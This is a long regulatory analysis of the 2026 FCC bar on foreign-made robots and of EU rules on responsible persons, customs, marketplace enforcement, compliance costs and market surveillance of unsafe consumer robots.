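Since 28 July 2026 the FCC has refused to authorise new models of most mobile robots made outside the United States. The FCC has stronger control over cheap robots than any other US agency, because a robot without its authorisation can't lawfully reach American buyers, even if it is safe.

### How robots joined the Covered List

The FCC keeps its Covered List under the Secure and Trusted Communications Networks Act of 2019. The first entries, in March 2021, named Huawei, ZTE and three other Chinese companies. In December 2025 the FCC began listing whole types of products based on where they are made, starting with drones. It added consumer routers in March 2026, then robots and connected power inverters in July.

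The FCC can't add equipment to its list on its own initiative, and it must do so when the security agencies tell it to. On 27 July, a group of agencies convened by the White House sent it a finding that foreign-made robots pose an unacceptable risk to national security. The FCC (2026) listed them the next day. *FCC adds foreign-produced power inverters and advanced robotic devices*, by the law firm Squire Patton Boggs, reports that the FCC did not reassess the evidence and advises companies to focus on applying for an exemption rather than on a legal challenge.

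### Which robots the definition covers

The entry covers "advanced robotic devices". The law firm Cooley (2026) sets out the definition, under which a mobile machine must meet all four of these conditions:

1. It is capable of locomotion, obstacle avoidance, navigation or movement on the ground.
2. It operates at a distance from a human operator or supervisor, following commands, sensor data or both.
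3. It weighs more than 4.4 pounds (2.0 kg), including any docking station.
4. It has a sensor that perceives its surroundings, a network connection of at least 200 kilobits per second in either direction, and software that controls its navigation, data collection or remote operation.

These conditions are easy to meet. A robot needs only one kind of movement to meet the first, and in August the FCC added that guided vehicles may be covered even if they follow a fixed path, according to Crowell & Moring's *FCC Clarifies Covered List for Power Inverters and Advanced Robotic Devices* (2026). A 200-kilobit-per-second connection carries only about 1.5 megabytes a minute, and Bluetooth is fast enough, according to Tom's Hardware's *FCC robot ban covers any ground robot over 4.4 pounds*. The software can run on a remote server, so the home helper's maker could not escape the definition by moving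 the robot's navigation to the cloud.

The bar does not cover connected road vehicles, vehicles that run only on rails, drones, unmanned underwater vehicles, medical devices (including powered wheelchairs), or fixed robots for industrial or medical use. Drones have their own entry on the list. That entry exempts toy drones, but the robot entry has no exemption for toys.

| Robot | Weight without dock | Covered if made abroad? | Reason |
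|---|---|---|---|
| Talking toy | 1.2 kg (2.6 lb) | Probably not | It is under the weight limit |
| Floor cleaner | Usually 3 to 4 kg | Yes | It navigates by itself and has Wi-Fi; the FCC has confirmed that robot vacuums are covered |
| Home helper | 12 kg (26 lb) | Yes | It drives around, so its arm does not make it a fixed robot |
| Small humanoid | 35 kg (77 lb) | Yes | The definition names humanoids |

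The talking toy's maker should check the weight of the charging dock. If the dock weighs more than about 0.8 kg, the toy and dock together exceed the weight limit. The toy would then fall outside the bar only if it can't move along the ground, for example because its motors only turn its head.

A toy that the Covered List's robot entry doesn't cover can still be refused authorisation because of its chips. Since 13 October, the FCC has refused to authorise certain devices with processors or other "logic-bearing" components from companies named on the list, wherever the device is made. The law firm Wiley reported in its *Covered List Roundup* of 27 October that the FCC had just barred two products containing chips from HiSilicon, a Huawei subsidiary. No central list names every company whose components trigger the rule, so a toy maker has to ask its chip suppliers who owns them.

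### What counts as foreign-produced

The test for "foreign-produced" comes from the Buy American rules for government purchases. A robot counts as domestic if it is manufactured in the United States and domestic components make up more than 65 percent of its total component cost. The threshold rises to 75 percent for items delivered from 2029. Components of unknown origin generally count as foreign, according to Morgan Lewis' *FCC Adds Foreign-Produced Advanced Robotic Devices and Power Inverters to Covered List* (2026).

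The bar applies regardless of the manufacturer's nationality. According to Fenwick's *FCC Bans New Foreign-Produced Advanced Robotic Devices and Power Inverters*, an American company with a factory in Canada or Japan is covered, while a foreign company that builds its robots in the United States may not be.

Suppose the Ohio importer wants to build a new version of the home helper itself. The parts cost $400: $120 for motors and gearboxes, $90 for circuit boards, $60 for the body, $50 for cameras and sensors, $40 for the battery, and $40 for cables and the charger. Assembly wages don't count.

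| Parts made in the United States | Domestic parts | All parts | Share | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Body, battery, cables and charger | $140 | $400 | 35% | Fails |
| The same, plus motors at $120 | $260 | $400 | 65% | Fails, because the share must exceed 65% |
| The same, plus motors at $200 | $340 | $480 | 71% | Passes until the end of 2028 |

American motors would probably cost more than Chinese ones. Because the test measures cost, the higher price would help the robot pass, but the buyer would pay the extra cost.

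The procurement rules generally waive the 65 percent test for commercial off-the-shelf goods, though the goods must still be made in the United States. If the FCC accepts this waiver, the first robot in the table would pass even though 65 percent of its parts by cost are foreign. The waiver may not help a new model, because procurement law defines off-the-shelf goods as products already sold in substantial quantities, and a robot waiting for authorisation has no American sales. Fenwick and Squire Patton Boggs both describe the 65 percent test without mentioning the waiver. A company that plans to rely on the waiver should get an answer from the FCC before renting a factory.

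### Models the FCC authorised earlier

Shops may keep importing and selling robots that the FCC authorised before 28 July 2026, and owners may keep using them, according to an FCC fact sheet (2026). The home helper was authorised before that date, so its maker can ship identical units to Ohio for years.

The maker can't change the robot much, though. Since December 2025, FCC rules have barred equipment on the Covered List from having even the small modifications that the agency usually permits without a new authorisation. Read literally, these rules would have stopped security updates for every foreign-made robot already in American homes. On the day of the listing, the FCC's *Office of Engineering and Technology Announces Waiver of Prohibitions* (2026) therefore allowed software and firmware updates that "mitigate harm to U.S. consumers" until at least 1 January 2029. These updates include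 security fixes and updates that keep a device working. If the supplier of the home helper's AI model retires it, an update that connects the robot to a replacement should qualify, but one that only adds a game fits the wording less well.

Hardware changes need an individual waiver. Based on how the FCC has treated routers, Cooley lists three likely conditions: the change does not improve the robot's performance or alter its functions, the maker does not market the result as a distinct model, and no foreign part replaces an American one. The testing company Nemko warns that changing a logic-bearing part makes an old model count as new. This is a serious problem for a small maker because suppliers discontinue Wi-Fi chips and processors every few years. When the home helper's processor goes out of production, its maker may need a waiver to keep building the same robot.

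The first hardware waiver for a robot went to Intel, a far larger company than the manufacturers this report covers. Intel asked for it because it feared that the robots in its US chip factories would no longer get equipment updates (Hess, 2026, *Intel requests FCC waiver from US foreign robot ban*). On 22 October the FCC granted a one-year waiver to avoid disrupting chip production for Intel's customers (Reuters, 2026, *FCC grants Intel waiver for foreign-made robotic devices*), a justification that a maker of household robots could not offer.

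Earlier authorisations may not be permanent either. On 21 July the FCC proposed to end imports and sales of some foreign-made "military-grade" drones that it had already authorised. The law firm Pillsbury takes this as a sign that the agency is willing to reopen old approvals. So far there is no such proposal for robots.

### Security updates after 2028

The update waiver ends too early for the length of time people keep robots. If it is not extended, a home helper robot sold in Ohio today can lawfully receive updates for about 25 months, and one sold in December 2028 for less than a month. Under the Cyber Resilience Act, identical robots sold in the EU from December 2027 must normally get at least five years of updates. If the waiver lapsed, the maker would have to send a security fix to EU owners but withhold it from US owners, even though the US rule is meant to protect Americans from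 hackers.

The FCC's waiver allowing updates is unlikely to lapse. The waiver for drones originally ran only to January 2027, but in May 2026 the agency extended it by two years. It is also working on permanent rules for equipment it authorised before a listing. Still, no company can yet promise American buyers five years of updates without a caveat, and one that advertises them risks a complaint to the FTC if the waiver ends.

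### Conditional approval

A new foreign-made model needs a *conditional approval*, an exemption that only the Department of War (the administration's name for the Defense Department) can grant. Applications go through the FCC and are due by 1 January 2028. Squire Patton Boggs describes the process as a national security review, with little resemblance to product certification. The applicant must provide:

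- its ownership, including everyone with a stake of 5 percent or more, the nationality of its directors, and any foreign government influence
- a full parts list with the country of origin of each component, the design and the software
- the share of its supply that comes from each country, its sole suppliers, and the reason it doesn't make the robot in the United States
- a dated plan to start or expand US production, with planned spending, hiring and factory space
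- the name of a person or office responsible for the plan, who reports progress every quarter

The department has no deadline for its decision, and the guidance describes no appeal. A company that knowingly breaks the terms or misleads the government loses its approval and can't apply again. Conventus Law reports that robot approvals, unlike those for routers, are indefinite. An earlier Wiley alert, *FCC Adds Foreign-Produced Power Inverters and Advanced Robotic Devices*, explains that robot approvals can cover a product line and permit later changes.

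The production plan is the main obstacle for the home helper's maker. If a modest assembly line in Ohio costs $400,000 to set up and the company sells 500 robots a year there, the line adds $160 to the cost of each robot over five years, before wages and rent. A firm with annual sales of 1.8 million euros would have to commit about a fifth of a year's revenue to a plan that the department might reject.

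### Approvals so far

The first approvals came on 9 September, six weeks after the listing. They cover four robot lawn mowers from the Swedish company Husqvarna, the 305v, 310v, 420v and 440v IQ, according to Vacuum Wars' *FCC Grants First Conditional Approvals for Foreign-Produced Robots* (2026). By 31 October, 13 manufacturers had exemptions, according to Schock's *US-Saugroboter-Bann* (2026), which relies on another German site's reading of the list. Matic, an American start-up, was the only vacuum maker among them, and its need for an exemption suggests that its vacuums would fail the domestic test.

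Roborock, Dreame and Ecovacs were not on the list. They may have been refused, may still be waiting, or may never have applied. The Covered List records approvals but not refusals, so outsiders can't work out how many applicants are refused.

The rule applies to every foreign country, but Morrison Foerster's *Foreign-Produced Technology in the Crosshairs* (2026) says it is widely understood to target Chinese technology. Squire Patton Boggs cites a Reuters report that officials were expected to exempt many non-Chinese suppliers, as they had for drones and routers. Husqvarna's quick approval is consistent with that report, but it is only one case.

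### Effects on makers and buyers

Buyers will notice the change slowly. Roborock launched a new vacuum, the Saros 20 Flow, in the United States in autumn 2026, presumably under an authorisation it already held. The five largest vacuum brands are all Chinese, and they can sell their current ranges while they decide whether to build American factories. A small brand with one or two authorised models will run out of products to sell sooner.

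Unitree is more exposed. It can still sell any robot dog or humanoid that the FCC authorised before 28 July, but humanoids improve quickly, and a 2025 model will look old by 2028. Its chances of an approval also seem poor, because the government's finding cites security faults in humanoids and robot dogs that match the ones researchers found in Unitree's products.

There is no good data yet on prices. The bar will probably leave buyers with fewer cheap robots to choose from, since firms that can't afford a US plant can't bring out new models. New robots built with American parts will probably cost more. Some makers will probably send more of their robots to Europe.

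### Arguments for and against the measure

The case for the measure starts with surveillance, because a household robot carries a camera and microphones from room to room. The security agencies fear that foreign intelligence services could use the data or "remotely commandeer the robots". They can cite real incidents, and K&L Gates' *FCC Adds Foreign-Produced Advanced Robotic Devices to the Covered List* (2026) mentions one that matches the DJI Romo case. The finding also refers to China's law on reporting vulnerabilities, which requires companies to report flaws in their products to the government within two days, so Chinese agencies could learn of a flaw before the maker has fixed it.

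The agencies also worry about dependence on foreign manufacturers. In the parallel finding on inverters, they cite one that, after a dispute with a distributor, remotely disabled units it had already sold. A robot maker that controls its own servers could do the same to its robots.

However, the place of manufacture is a poor guide to whether a robot is secure. A vacuum built in Ohio could have the same server fault as DJI's. The domestic test doesn't cover who writes the software or where the server is, so a robot with 70 percent American parts could pass while sending its camera pictures to Shenzhen. A well-secured Japanese robot still needs an exemption.

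The measure also leaves the existing risk in place. The models that prompted it can stay on sale if the FCC had already authorised them, and federal agencies may keep buying them. The home helper's maker can't release a successor with a safer arm or a better security chip. It may not be able to upgrade the old model either, because hardware changes made under a waiver should not improve performance. Defenders can reply that withdrawing millions of robots would harm their owners, and that a rule about where robots are made is far easier to enforce than a review of every model's code.

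That reply has some force, but it supports the measure mainly as industrial policy. A rule about where robots are made at least addresses dependence on Chinese factories. Security requirements like those in the EU's Cyber Resilience Act would do more to stop strangers from looking through a robot's camera, and a 15-person company could meet them without building a US factory.

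## Importing robots into the EU: who answers for them and what compliance costs

The EU has no equivalent of the FCC's bar, so the home helper's maker can keep launching new models there. However, each robot needs a *responsible person*, a company established in the EU that answers for it to the authorities. Regulation (EU) 2019/1020, on market surveillance, requires one for products under most CE marking laws, including those on machinery, toys and radio equipment. Since December 2024 the General Product Safety Regulation has required one for other consumer goods.

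### Who can be the responsible person

The responsible person is a role that one of these companies takes on:

- the manufacturer, if it is established in the EU
- the importer, meaning the EU company that first supplies a product from outside the EU
- an authorised representative, an EU company that the manufacturer has appointed in writing
- a fulfilment provider, if none of the others exists

A fulfilment provider is a business, other than a postal or courier firm, that performs at least two of four services (storing, packing, addressing and dispatching) for goods it does not own.

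The responsible person must check that the declaration of conformity and the technical file exist, keep the declaration ready for inspectors, and make sure authorities get the file if they ask for it. The responsible person must also report risks and help to correct them. Their name and postal address must be on the robot, the packaging, the parcel or a document inside.

None of these tasks is an independent safety test. A representative in the Netherlands may hold the declarations of hundreds of foreign sellers without ever seeing a home-helper robot. The manufacturer must design a safe robot and write the technical file, and it can't delegate those duties to the representative.

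### Three routes to a buyer in Lyon

Suppose the home helper's maker has an authorised representative in the Netherlands. It can sell to a French distributor, keep its own stock in a Polish warehouse, or post each robot from Shenzhen.

| | French distributor | Warehouse in Poland | Parcel from Shenzhen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who sells to the buyer | The distributor or a shop | The maker | The maker |
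| Responsible person | The distributor, as importer | The Dutch representative; without one, the warehouse company | The Dutch representative; without one, nobody, and the sale is unlawful |
| Who must check the papers | The importer, then any shop | The representative | The representative |
| EU customs charges | Ordinary duty | Ordinary duty | Ordinary duty and a 2-euro handling fee |

Selling through a distributor costs the maker the most. If the distributor keeps a quarter of the 900-euro price, the maker gives up 225 euros per robot. In return, a company that has to put its own name on the robot looks at it before it reaches the buyer.

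With the warehouse, the maker can deliver faster and keep the full price, minus storage and postage. Warehouse companies have a reason to insist that foreign clients appoint a representative, because the role otherwise falls to them.

EU product law applies to a robot shipped from Shenzhen if the maker's web shop targets EU buyers, for instance by offering delivery to France and prices in euros. Customs officers can hold a parcel that lacks the responsible person's details, but they open very few parcels.

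### What importers and distributors must check

Before selling a home robot in the EU, the importer must make sure that the manufacturer has carried out the conformity assessment and written the technical file. The robot must have the CE marking, the manufacturer's contact details, the declaration of conformity and instructions in the buyer's language. The importer must add its own name and address and keep a copy of the declaration for at least ten years. It must also test samples and keep a register of complaints where the risks justify it, as they probably do for a robot with a moving arm in a family home.

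A shop further down the supply chain only has to check the marking, the documents, and the names of the manufacturer and importer. Neither the importer nor the shop may sell a robot that it has reason to believe breaks the rules.

The importer must be able to get the technical file to an authority, but a small manufacturer in Shenzhen may not want the importer to read its source code. Their contract can require the manufacturer to send the file straight to the authority within a few days.

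The Cyber Resilience Act adds duties for importers and distributors from 11 December 2027. According to *EU Trends and Developments* (Schroeder, Weiler and colleagues, 2026), they must alert the manufacturer and the authorities if they learn of a significant cybersecurity risk. If they learn that the manufacturer has closed and can no longer meet its duties, they must tell the authorities and, as far as possible, the robots' owners.

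### When a seller becomes the manufacturer

An importer or distributor becomes the manufacturer if it sells the robot under its own brand or changes it in a way that may affect its compliance. A German retail chain that orders 300 home-help robots with its own logo from a Shenzhen firm must therefore sign the declaration of conformity and hold the technical file itself. It may rely on the firm's test reports if its contract gives it access to them.

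Printing the importer's address on the label does not have this effect, because the law requires that address. Neither does adding a French manual. Loading different control software or fitting a stronger gripper probably does. A shop that replaces the charger with a cheaper one takes the same risk, because the charger affects the danger of a battery fire.

### What marketplaces must do

A marketplace that only lists the home-helper robot is not its importer or responsible person. If it also stores and ships the robot from an EU warehouse, it is a fulfilment provider and can become the responsible person.

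The General Product Safety Regulation gives every marketplace some duties of its own. It must register with Safety Gate, the EU's alert system for dangerous products. It must remove a dangerous listing within two working days of an authority's order and deal with safety complaints from anyone else within three. Each listing must show a picture of the product, its warnings, and the names and addresses of the manufacturer and, if the manufacturer is outside the EU, the responsible person. The marketplace must also contact buyers directly about recalls and suspend sellers who often offer unsafe goods.

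The Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms, requires marketplaces to collect traders' identity and contact details before letting them sell, and to make their best efforts to check them. Small marketplaces are exempt from this. Platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU must also assess and reduce the risks their service creates, including the sale of illegal products. The European Commission enforces that duty itself and can impose fines of up to 6 percent of worldwide turnover.

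Neither law requires a marketplace to test products or check that a CE marking is justified. A seller can give the address of a representative it has never paid, and the listing will look complete to anyone who doesn't write to that address.

### The cases against Temu, AliExpress and Shein

The European Commission has fined two Chinese marketplaces over unsafe goods. On 28 May 2026, it fined Temu €200 million because the company's 2024 risk assessment relied on general information about online shopping and underestimated how often buyers come across illegal items. According to the Commission's *Commission fines Temu €200 million for breaching the Digital Services Act* (2026), an independent testing organisation bought goods on Temu and found that a very high percentage of the chargers failed basic safety tests, and that many baby toys contained too much of a restricted chemical or had parts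 that could come off and choke a child.

On 26 October, the Commission accepted Temu's plan for correcting the breach. *EU forces Temu to act after €200m fine under European digital law* (The Brussels Times, 2026) reported that Temu has four months from that date to produce an interim assessment.

A second finding against Temu, about its measures to reduce the risk, followed on 17 November. It is preliminary, so Temu can still reply before the Commission decides on another fine. The Brussels Times' *Temu faces monumental fines as EU flags weak safeguards for unsafe products* (2026) lists the faults. Temu asks sellers for test reports on very few products and often does not check those it receives. It classes toys and electronics as high risk but does not give them priority for physical checks. When Temu closes a trader's store, the trader can keep selling through its other stores.

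AliExpress received the larger fine, 550 million euros, on 20 July. The Commission found that it had failed to assess or reduce the risk of illegal products (*Commission fines AliExpress €550 million for breaching the Digital Services Act*, 2026). The company had until 20 October to submit its own plan, and it intends to appeal (Oelofse, *AliExpress hit with record EU fine*, 2026).

The Shein case is at an earlier stage. The Commission opened formal proceedings on 17 February, partly over illegal products (European Commission, *Commission launches investigation into Shein under the Digital Services Act*, 2026). The investigation was still open in August, when García Ropero's *Shein afronta multas potenciales de hasta 3.800 millones* (2026) described it as the source of Shein's heaviest potential penalty in Europe.

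These cases concern how the platforms handle risk in general, so a fine does not take any particular charger or toy off sale. They matter to robot makers because the platforms may have to change their practices. If Temu had to demand and check a test report for every electronic toy, the talking toy's maker would lose nothing, since it already has one. A competitor without a report would have to forge one or leave the platform, so checking reports matters as much as collecting them.

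### Parcels and customs

Until mid-2026, the EU charged no customs duty on consignments worth 150 euros or less that sellers outside the EU sent directly to buyers. Almost 5.9 billion items arrived in such consignments in 2025, according to the European Commission's *Guidance and legal text on temporary flat fee on low-value imports* (2026). The EU and the United States have both ended their exemptions, and the EU has since reformed its customs rules.

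| Date | Change |
|---|---|
| 2 May 2025 | The US ends its exemption, for parcels worth up to $800, for goods from China and Hong Kong |
| 29 August 2025 | The US ends it for all other countries |
| 1 July 2026 | The EU ends its exemption and charges 3 euros for each type of item in parcels worth up to 150 euros |
| 21 September 2026 | The EU customs reform enters into force, with changes in stages |
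| 1 November 2026 | A permanent EU handling fee of 2 euros per type of product starts, for parcels of any value; sellers must give customs a product identifier |
| 1 July 2028 | Ordinary duties replace the 3-euro charge; platforms and sellers count as importers |

The fees hardly affect the more expensive robots. The 2-euro handling fee described in *EU to introduce handling fee on small parcels coming into the bloc* (Van Dessel, 2026) is 0.2 percent of the price of a home helper sent by parcel. For the talking toy, the two charges total 5 euros, or 5.6 percent of its price. Neither charge applies to a toy that arrives by container and is stored in a Polish warehouse, though the shipment is subject to ordinary duty. This gives sellers of cheap robots a reason to use the route where an EU company handles the goods before sale. Both charges are the same for compliant and dangerous goods, so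 they don't reward a seller for following safety law.

The product identifiers should help more with safety, because customs officers can compare them with those of products that authorities have already found dangerous. A seller who has just renamed its toy would escape that check.

The number of small parcels fell quickly after July. Euronews reported a drop of 30 to 40 percent in late August in *EU tax* (2026), and of 60 percent over three months in *EU to impose €2 fee on all packages entering the bloc* (2026). Some of the goods may now be arriving in bulk shipments instead.

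The largest legal change is a customs reform due in 2028, which will make the platform or distant seller the importer for customs purposes and require it to make sure the goods meet EU law. The European Commission (2026) acknowledged that the current system makes individual consumers responsible for the compliance of parcels sent directly to their homes. The accounting firm EY, writing before the reform was formally adopted, gave 1 July 2028 as the start date. Serious breaches can cost a company up to 6 percent of the value of its previous year's imports, according to The Brussels Times' *EU targets non-EU platforms with strict customs reforms and penalties overhaul* (2026).

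If the home helper's maker sells from its own website, it will be the importer and will have to plan for the tighter customs rules. Sellers without an EU establishment must use a representative that customs has certified as reliable, according to The Brussels Times' *MEPs back tighter customs rules with new fees and oversight* (2026). A cheap service that only lends its address will no longer be enough.

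### Whether US rules diverted parcels to Europe

Import totals give only weak support to European retailers' fear that Chinese sellers would send to Europe what they could no longer send duty-free to the United States. The Commission counted about 2.3 billion low-value items in 2023 and 4.6 billion in 2024, so the number doubled in the year before the US exemption ended. It grew by 28 percent in 2025, the year the exemption ended. Growth might have slowed even more without diverted parcels, but a slowdown is not what a surge caused by the US change would look like.

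There is no firm evidence yet that makers are diverting robots from the United States to Europe either. Germany was the largest export destination for Chinese robot vacuums in early 2026, but that was months before the FCC's bar. Makers can still send their authorised models to the United States, so they have little stock to redirect. Diversion is more likely to appear in new products, because makers can still sell a model in Europe if it can't get FCC authorisation.

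### What compliance costs per robot

Most compliance costs are fixed. Writing the risk assessment, testing the arm, battery and radio, and translating the manual cost about the same for 200 robots as for 20,000. If these costs total *F* and the maker sells *N* robots, they add *F* / *N* to the cost of each robot.

Suppose the home helper's maker spends 60,000 euros before the first sale. If it recovers the money from the 2,000 robots it sells in the first year, that comes to 30 euros each, or 3.3 percent of the price. A maker that sold 200 would have to add 300 euros to each.

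Security updates cost more than the tests. In the earlier calculation, the engineer who supports the robot for eight years costs 480,000 euros over three years of sales.

| Cost per robot | 200 a year | 2,000 a year | 20,000 a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assessment and tests, for robots sold in the first year | €300 | €30 | €3 |
| Security updates | €800 | €80 | €8 |
| Total | €1,100 | €110 | €11 |
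| Share of the 900-euro price | 122% | 12% | 1% |

A maker of 200 robots a year could employ the engineer one day a week, which would cut the cost of updates to 160 euros a robot. But a flaw in the login takes as long to fix for 600 owners as for 60,000, and attacks can happen on days when the engineer isn't working.

Official estimates are lower because they include large firms in the average. When the Commission proposed the Cyber Resilience Act in 2022, it expected compliance to cost companies up to 29 billion euros, about 2 percent of their 1,485 billion euros in turnover. For the home helper's maker, 2 percent of sales is 36,000 euros a year, which would not pay for the one engineer.

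The talking toy may need more outside assessment. In its 2021 proposal for the AI Act, the Commission estimated that compliance for a typical high-risk system would cost 6,000 to 7,000 euros, plus 3,000 to 7,500 euros for verification. Spread over 2,000 toys, that is between 4.50 and 7.25 euros each, or 5 to 8 percent of the 90-euro price. The estimate excludes setting up a quality management system from scratch, which a study for the Commission put at 193,000 to 330,000 euros. Spread over the same 2,000 toys, that would be more than the price of each toy. The simplified system for small firms should cost far less, but how much less is not yet known.

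A responsible person costs little by comparison. Companies that act as representatives advertise prices of a few hundred euros a year, well under one euro per home helper.

### Small makers and sellers who skip the rules

Small firms are not exempt from the duties of importers and responsible persons. The available relief, such as the simplified technical file and lower notified body charges under the Cyber Resilience Act, mostly reduces paperwork and outside fees. Each member state also has a Product Contact Point that answers companies' questions about product rules for free. None of these measures covers the cost of the engineer, which is the largest item in the table.

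Small makers can reduce the fixed cost of compliance through design choices. A tested radio module saves some of the radio tests, and a conventional safety controller avoids the notified body assessment that one using machine learning would need. If several models share one computer and one set of software, one team can write the fixes for all of them. Building fewer models and selling each for longer may be cheapest.

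A seller that ignores the rules avoids these compliance costs. It could sell a robot like the home helper for 790 euros and earn as much on each as the compliant maker does at 900. Buyers can't tell the difference, because the seller can print the CE marking on its robot too. Its likely punishment depends on whether an authority examines the robot and can enforce a penalty, which is hard if the seller has no assets in the EU. Stricter rules therefore increase this seller's cost advantage unless enforcement also improves.

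### Who is left in the market

Fixed compliance costs add little to the cost of each robot for large brands. In the second quarter of 2026, the five leading vacuum brands sold an average of about 1.2 million units each. At that rate, a brand with 20 models would sell about 240,000 of each per year, and 60,000 euros of testing per model would add 25 cents to the cost of each vacuum sold in a year. The same tests take up a larger share of the price for smaller brands, which sell fewer units and already charge less.

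This concentration came before most of the new rules, so compliance costs did not create it. iRobot, the best-known Western robot vacuum brand, had once sold far more than any small maker in this report, but it filed for bankruptcy in December 2025 after years of falling sales. Ownership passed to Picea, the Chinese company that built its robots.

The sale shows that a factory can end up owning the brand it supplies. A contract manufacturer already has the design files, the test results and often the software, so it needs only a brand name and an EU representative to sell directly. A small brand that buys finished robots from such a factory therefore depends on a possible competitor for software updates.

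The US ban could make the European market harder for small brands. In the US, $300 to $500 now buys a robot vacuum with laser mapping and a self-emptying dock, which the consumer technology site Techlicious attributes partly to Chinese makers undercutting one another. If those makers launch their 2027 models only in Europe and Asia, more of that competition will take place in the EU, where a small maker also has to recover its testing and update costs.

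## How authorities find unsafe robots and why many are missed

A seller that skips the rules can offer a robot like the home helper for 790 euros and loses nothing until an authority examines the robot. Inspectors in the EU and the United States examine only a tiny share of the goods on sale, so they mostly learn about dangerous robots from injured owners, rival companies or researchers.

### From a complaint in Lyon to a recall

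Suppose this robot's arm has no speed limit and cuts a child's lip in Lyon. The parents can report it on SignalConso, the French government's complaints website, or through the EU's Consumer Safety Gateway. An inspector looks up the responsible person in the listing and asks for the declaration of conformity and the technical file. She can also buy one of the robots under a false identity, so that the seller doesn't pick out a good one, and have a laboratory measure how hard the arm hits.

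If the robot fails, the authority sends the seller its findings and normally gives it at least 10 working days to respond, though it can act at once if the danger is urgent. It then orders the seller to fix the robot, stop selling it or recall it by a set date. If the seller does nothing, the authority bans the robot and orders marketplaces to remove it. The authority also enters the robot in Safety Gate so that authorities in other countries can look for it.

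Other member states can dispute the ban. Under the Cyber Resilience Act, they have three months to object, and the Commission must decide within nine months whether the ban was justified, according to *Decoding the Cyber Resilience Act*, a guide by the law firm Freshfields. The Machinery Regulation has a similar procedure.

These steps depend on reaching the responsible person at the address given. If the address is false, nobody hands over the file or organises the recall. A marketplace must then contact the buyers, but if the seller used its own web shop, only the seller may know who they are. The authority can publish a warning, but owners may not see it.

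### What the Safety Gate figures measure

National authorities entered 4,671 alerts in Safety Gate in 2025, 13 percent more than in 2024 and the most since the system started in 2003, according to *Commission's 2025 Safety Gate Report shows increased action against dangerous products* (European Commission, 2026). They also reported 5,794 follow-up actions, such as withdrawals and border refusals, an increase of 35 percent.

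The Commission takes the record number of alerts as a sign that the system works better. The Euronews journalist Iraola Iribarren (2026), in *Record number of dangerous products intercepted by the EU in 2025*, took it to mean that creams, toys and chargers are more dangerous than ever. The number of alerts isn't enough to tell which reading is right, because it rises both when more dangerous goods arrive and when inspectors look harder.

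The alerts are a poor guide to robots in any case. The Commission's summary doesn't count robots separately, so a talking toy would be counted as a toy and a floor cleaner as an electrical appliance. Cosmetics accounted for 36 percent of the alerts, toys for 16 percent and electrical appliances for 11 percent. More than half of the alerts concerned chemicals, for which laboratories have routine tests, and only 14 percent concerned injuries.

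The few known robot recalls mostly concern ordinary hardware faults. In 2023, for example, the Shenzhen company Aiper recalled a cordless pool-cleaning robot in the United States because it could overheat and catch fire. Recalls for AI behaviour could be few because such faults are rare, or because nobody tests for them. The security flaws described earlier in vacuums and robot dogs support the second explanation, since researchers, a hobbyist and a South Korean consumer agency, rather than European inspectors, found most of them.

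### Checks at the border and online

Customs officers made 387,588 product checks in 2025, according to Il Sole 24 Ore, while nearly six billion items entered the EU. That is about 65 checks per million items. The rate was 82 per million in 2024, according to The Brussels Times, and about 200 in 2022, when far fewer items arrived.

Customs officers held the goods for further examination in 53 percent of their 2025 checks, Il Sole 24 Ore reported. They choose suspicious shipments to check, so this figure is a poor guide to the rest. Performance also varies widely between national authorities, according to *EU customs controls fail to keep pace with e-commerce surge, report shows* (Pandiello, 2026).

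The best evidence on goods sent directly to buyers comes from a joint operation in which officers checked 20,000 toys and small electronic products. More than half broke EU rules, according to the European Commission's *Large scale EU customs control action* (2026). Laboratories tested a selection and found 84 percent of it dangerous, but the Commission's announcement doesn't give the size of the selection or explain how officials chose it.

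According to Agence Europe's *EU market is still facing an upsurge in non-compliant small packages*, the operation ran from April to June 2025 and concentrated on Shein, Temu, AliExpress and Amazon. The sample was large but not representative, because officers didn't draw it at random. A product can also break the rules just by lacking an address. The results therefore don't show that half of all imported toys are unsafe, or that 84 percent are.

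Even if the non-compliance rate were much lower, customs would still miss nearly all offending parcels. In 2024 officers identified only 1.2 non-compliant items per million small parcels, Agence Europe reported. If 1 percent of those parcels broke the rules, customs caught about one offending parcel in 8,300.

Online checks cover more sellers but reveal less about the goods. In a 2026 sweep, authorities examined nearly 1,700 listings for childcare and gym products on 35 marketplaces and found that 42 percent lacked required information, according to The Brussels Times' *EU spotlights progress in product safety rules, but 42% listings fall short* (2026). Ninety-one percent of the marketplaces were registered in Safety Gate, up from 53 percent a year earlier. Nobody tested the products, and none of the listings were for robots.

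### Too few inspectors who can test a robot

A laboratory can check in minutes whether a toy's eyes come off, but a security specialist may need days to find a flaw in a robot's login. A language model can also answer the same question differently each time, so a single test may miss an unsafe answer. A machinery inspector may be good at measuring forces but have no colleague who can examine the servers.

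Many member states, including Germany, also missed the AI Act's deadline of 2 August 2025 for naming their authorities. The Cyber Resilience Act's reporting system was in better order, although being listed doesn't mean a response team has enough staff. ENISA had listed a team for each of the 27 states by 4 September 2026, a week before the reporting duty began, according to ComplexDiscovery's *Cyber Resilience Act reporting starts Sept. 11 on an unfinished platform* (2026).

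### Sellers who come back

A French authority can fine a company in Shenzhen, but the fine is hard to collect if the company has no EU bank account, warehouse or subsidiary. The seller can abandon its account, rename the robot and list it again with new photographs. The Commission found that banned Temu traders kept selling through their other stores, which suggests that this is easy.

Dangerous goods also remain on sale, or return, after authorities have identified them. In 2025 the Commission's web crawler scanned more than 1.6 million websites and found over 20,800 products that were already in Safety Gate. The crawler helps authorities deal with known cases, but it can't discover a dangerous robot that no inspector has tested. It may also miss one that has been tested if the robot is sold under a new name and picture.

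The home helper's maker is easier to punish because it has a real representative, a distributor and a brand to protect. Authorities could therefore spend much of their time correcting companies that respond to them.

### Updates and remote services

Suppose the laboratory finds that the 790-euro robot hits too hard, and the seller sends out an update that slows the arm. If the update works, it is the fastest possible recall. The authority must then test the new version, because a certificate or test report describes only one robot running one version of its software. A later update could restore the old speed to please customers who complained.

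Before testing, the inspector should therefore record the software version and keep the robot offline so that the software can't change during the test. She could later buy another robot and compare the two. From 20 January 2027, the log of safety software versions required by the Machinery Regulation will help with this, if the seller has built one.

An authority might also have the seller switch off the remote service. If the robot can't move without it, this quickly ends the danger, but it leaves the owner with a 12 kg robot that doesn't work and no refund. If the arm also responds to buttons in a local app, cutting off the service removes the AI, but the arm can still move fast. Owners of Moxie, a $799 children's robot that depended on remote servers, learned in December 2024 that it would stop working because its American maker, Embodied, had run out of money. A safety order against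 a similar robot would have the same effect, though Embodied's closure had nothing to do with safety.

### Fines and when they start

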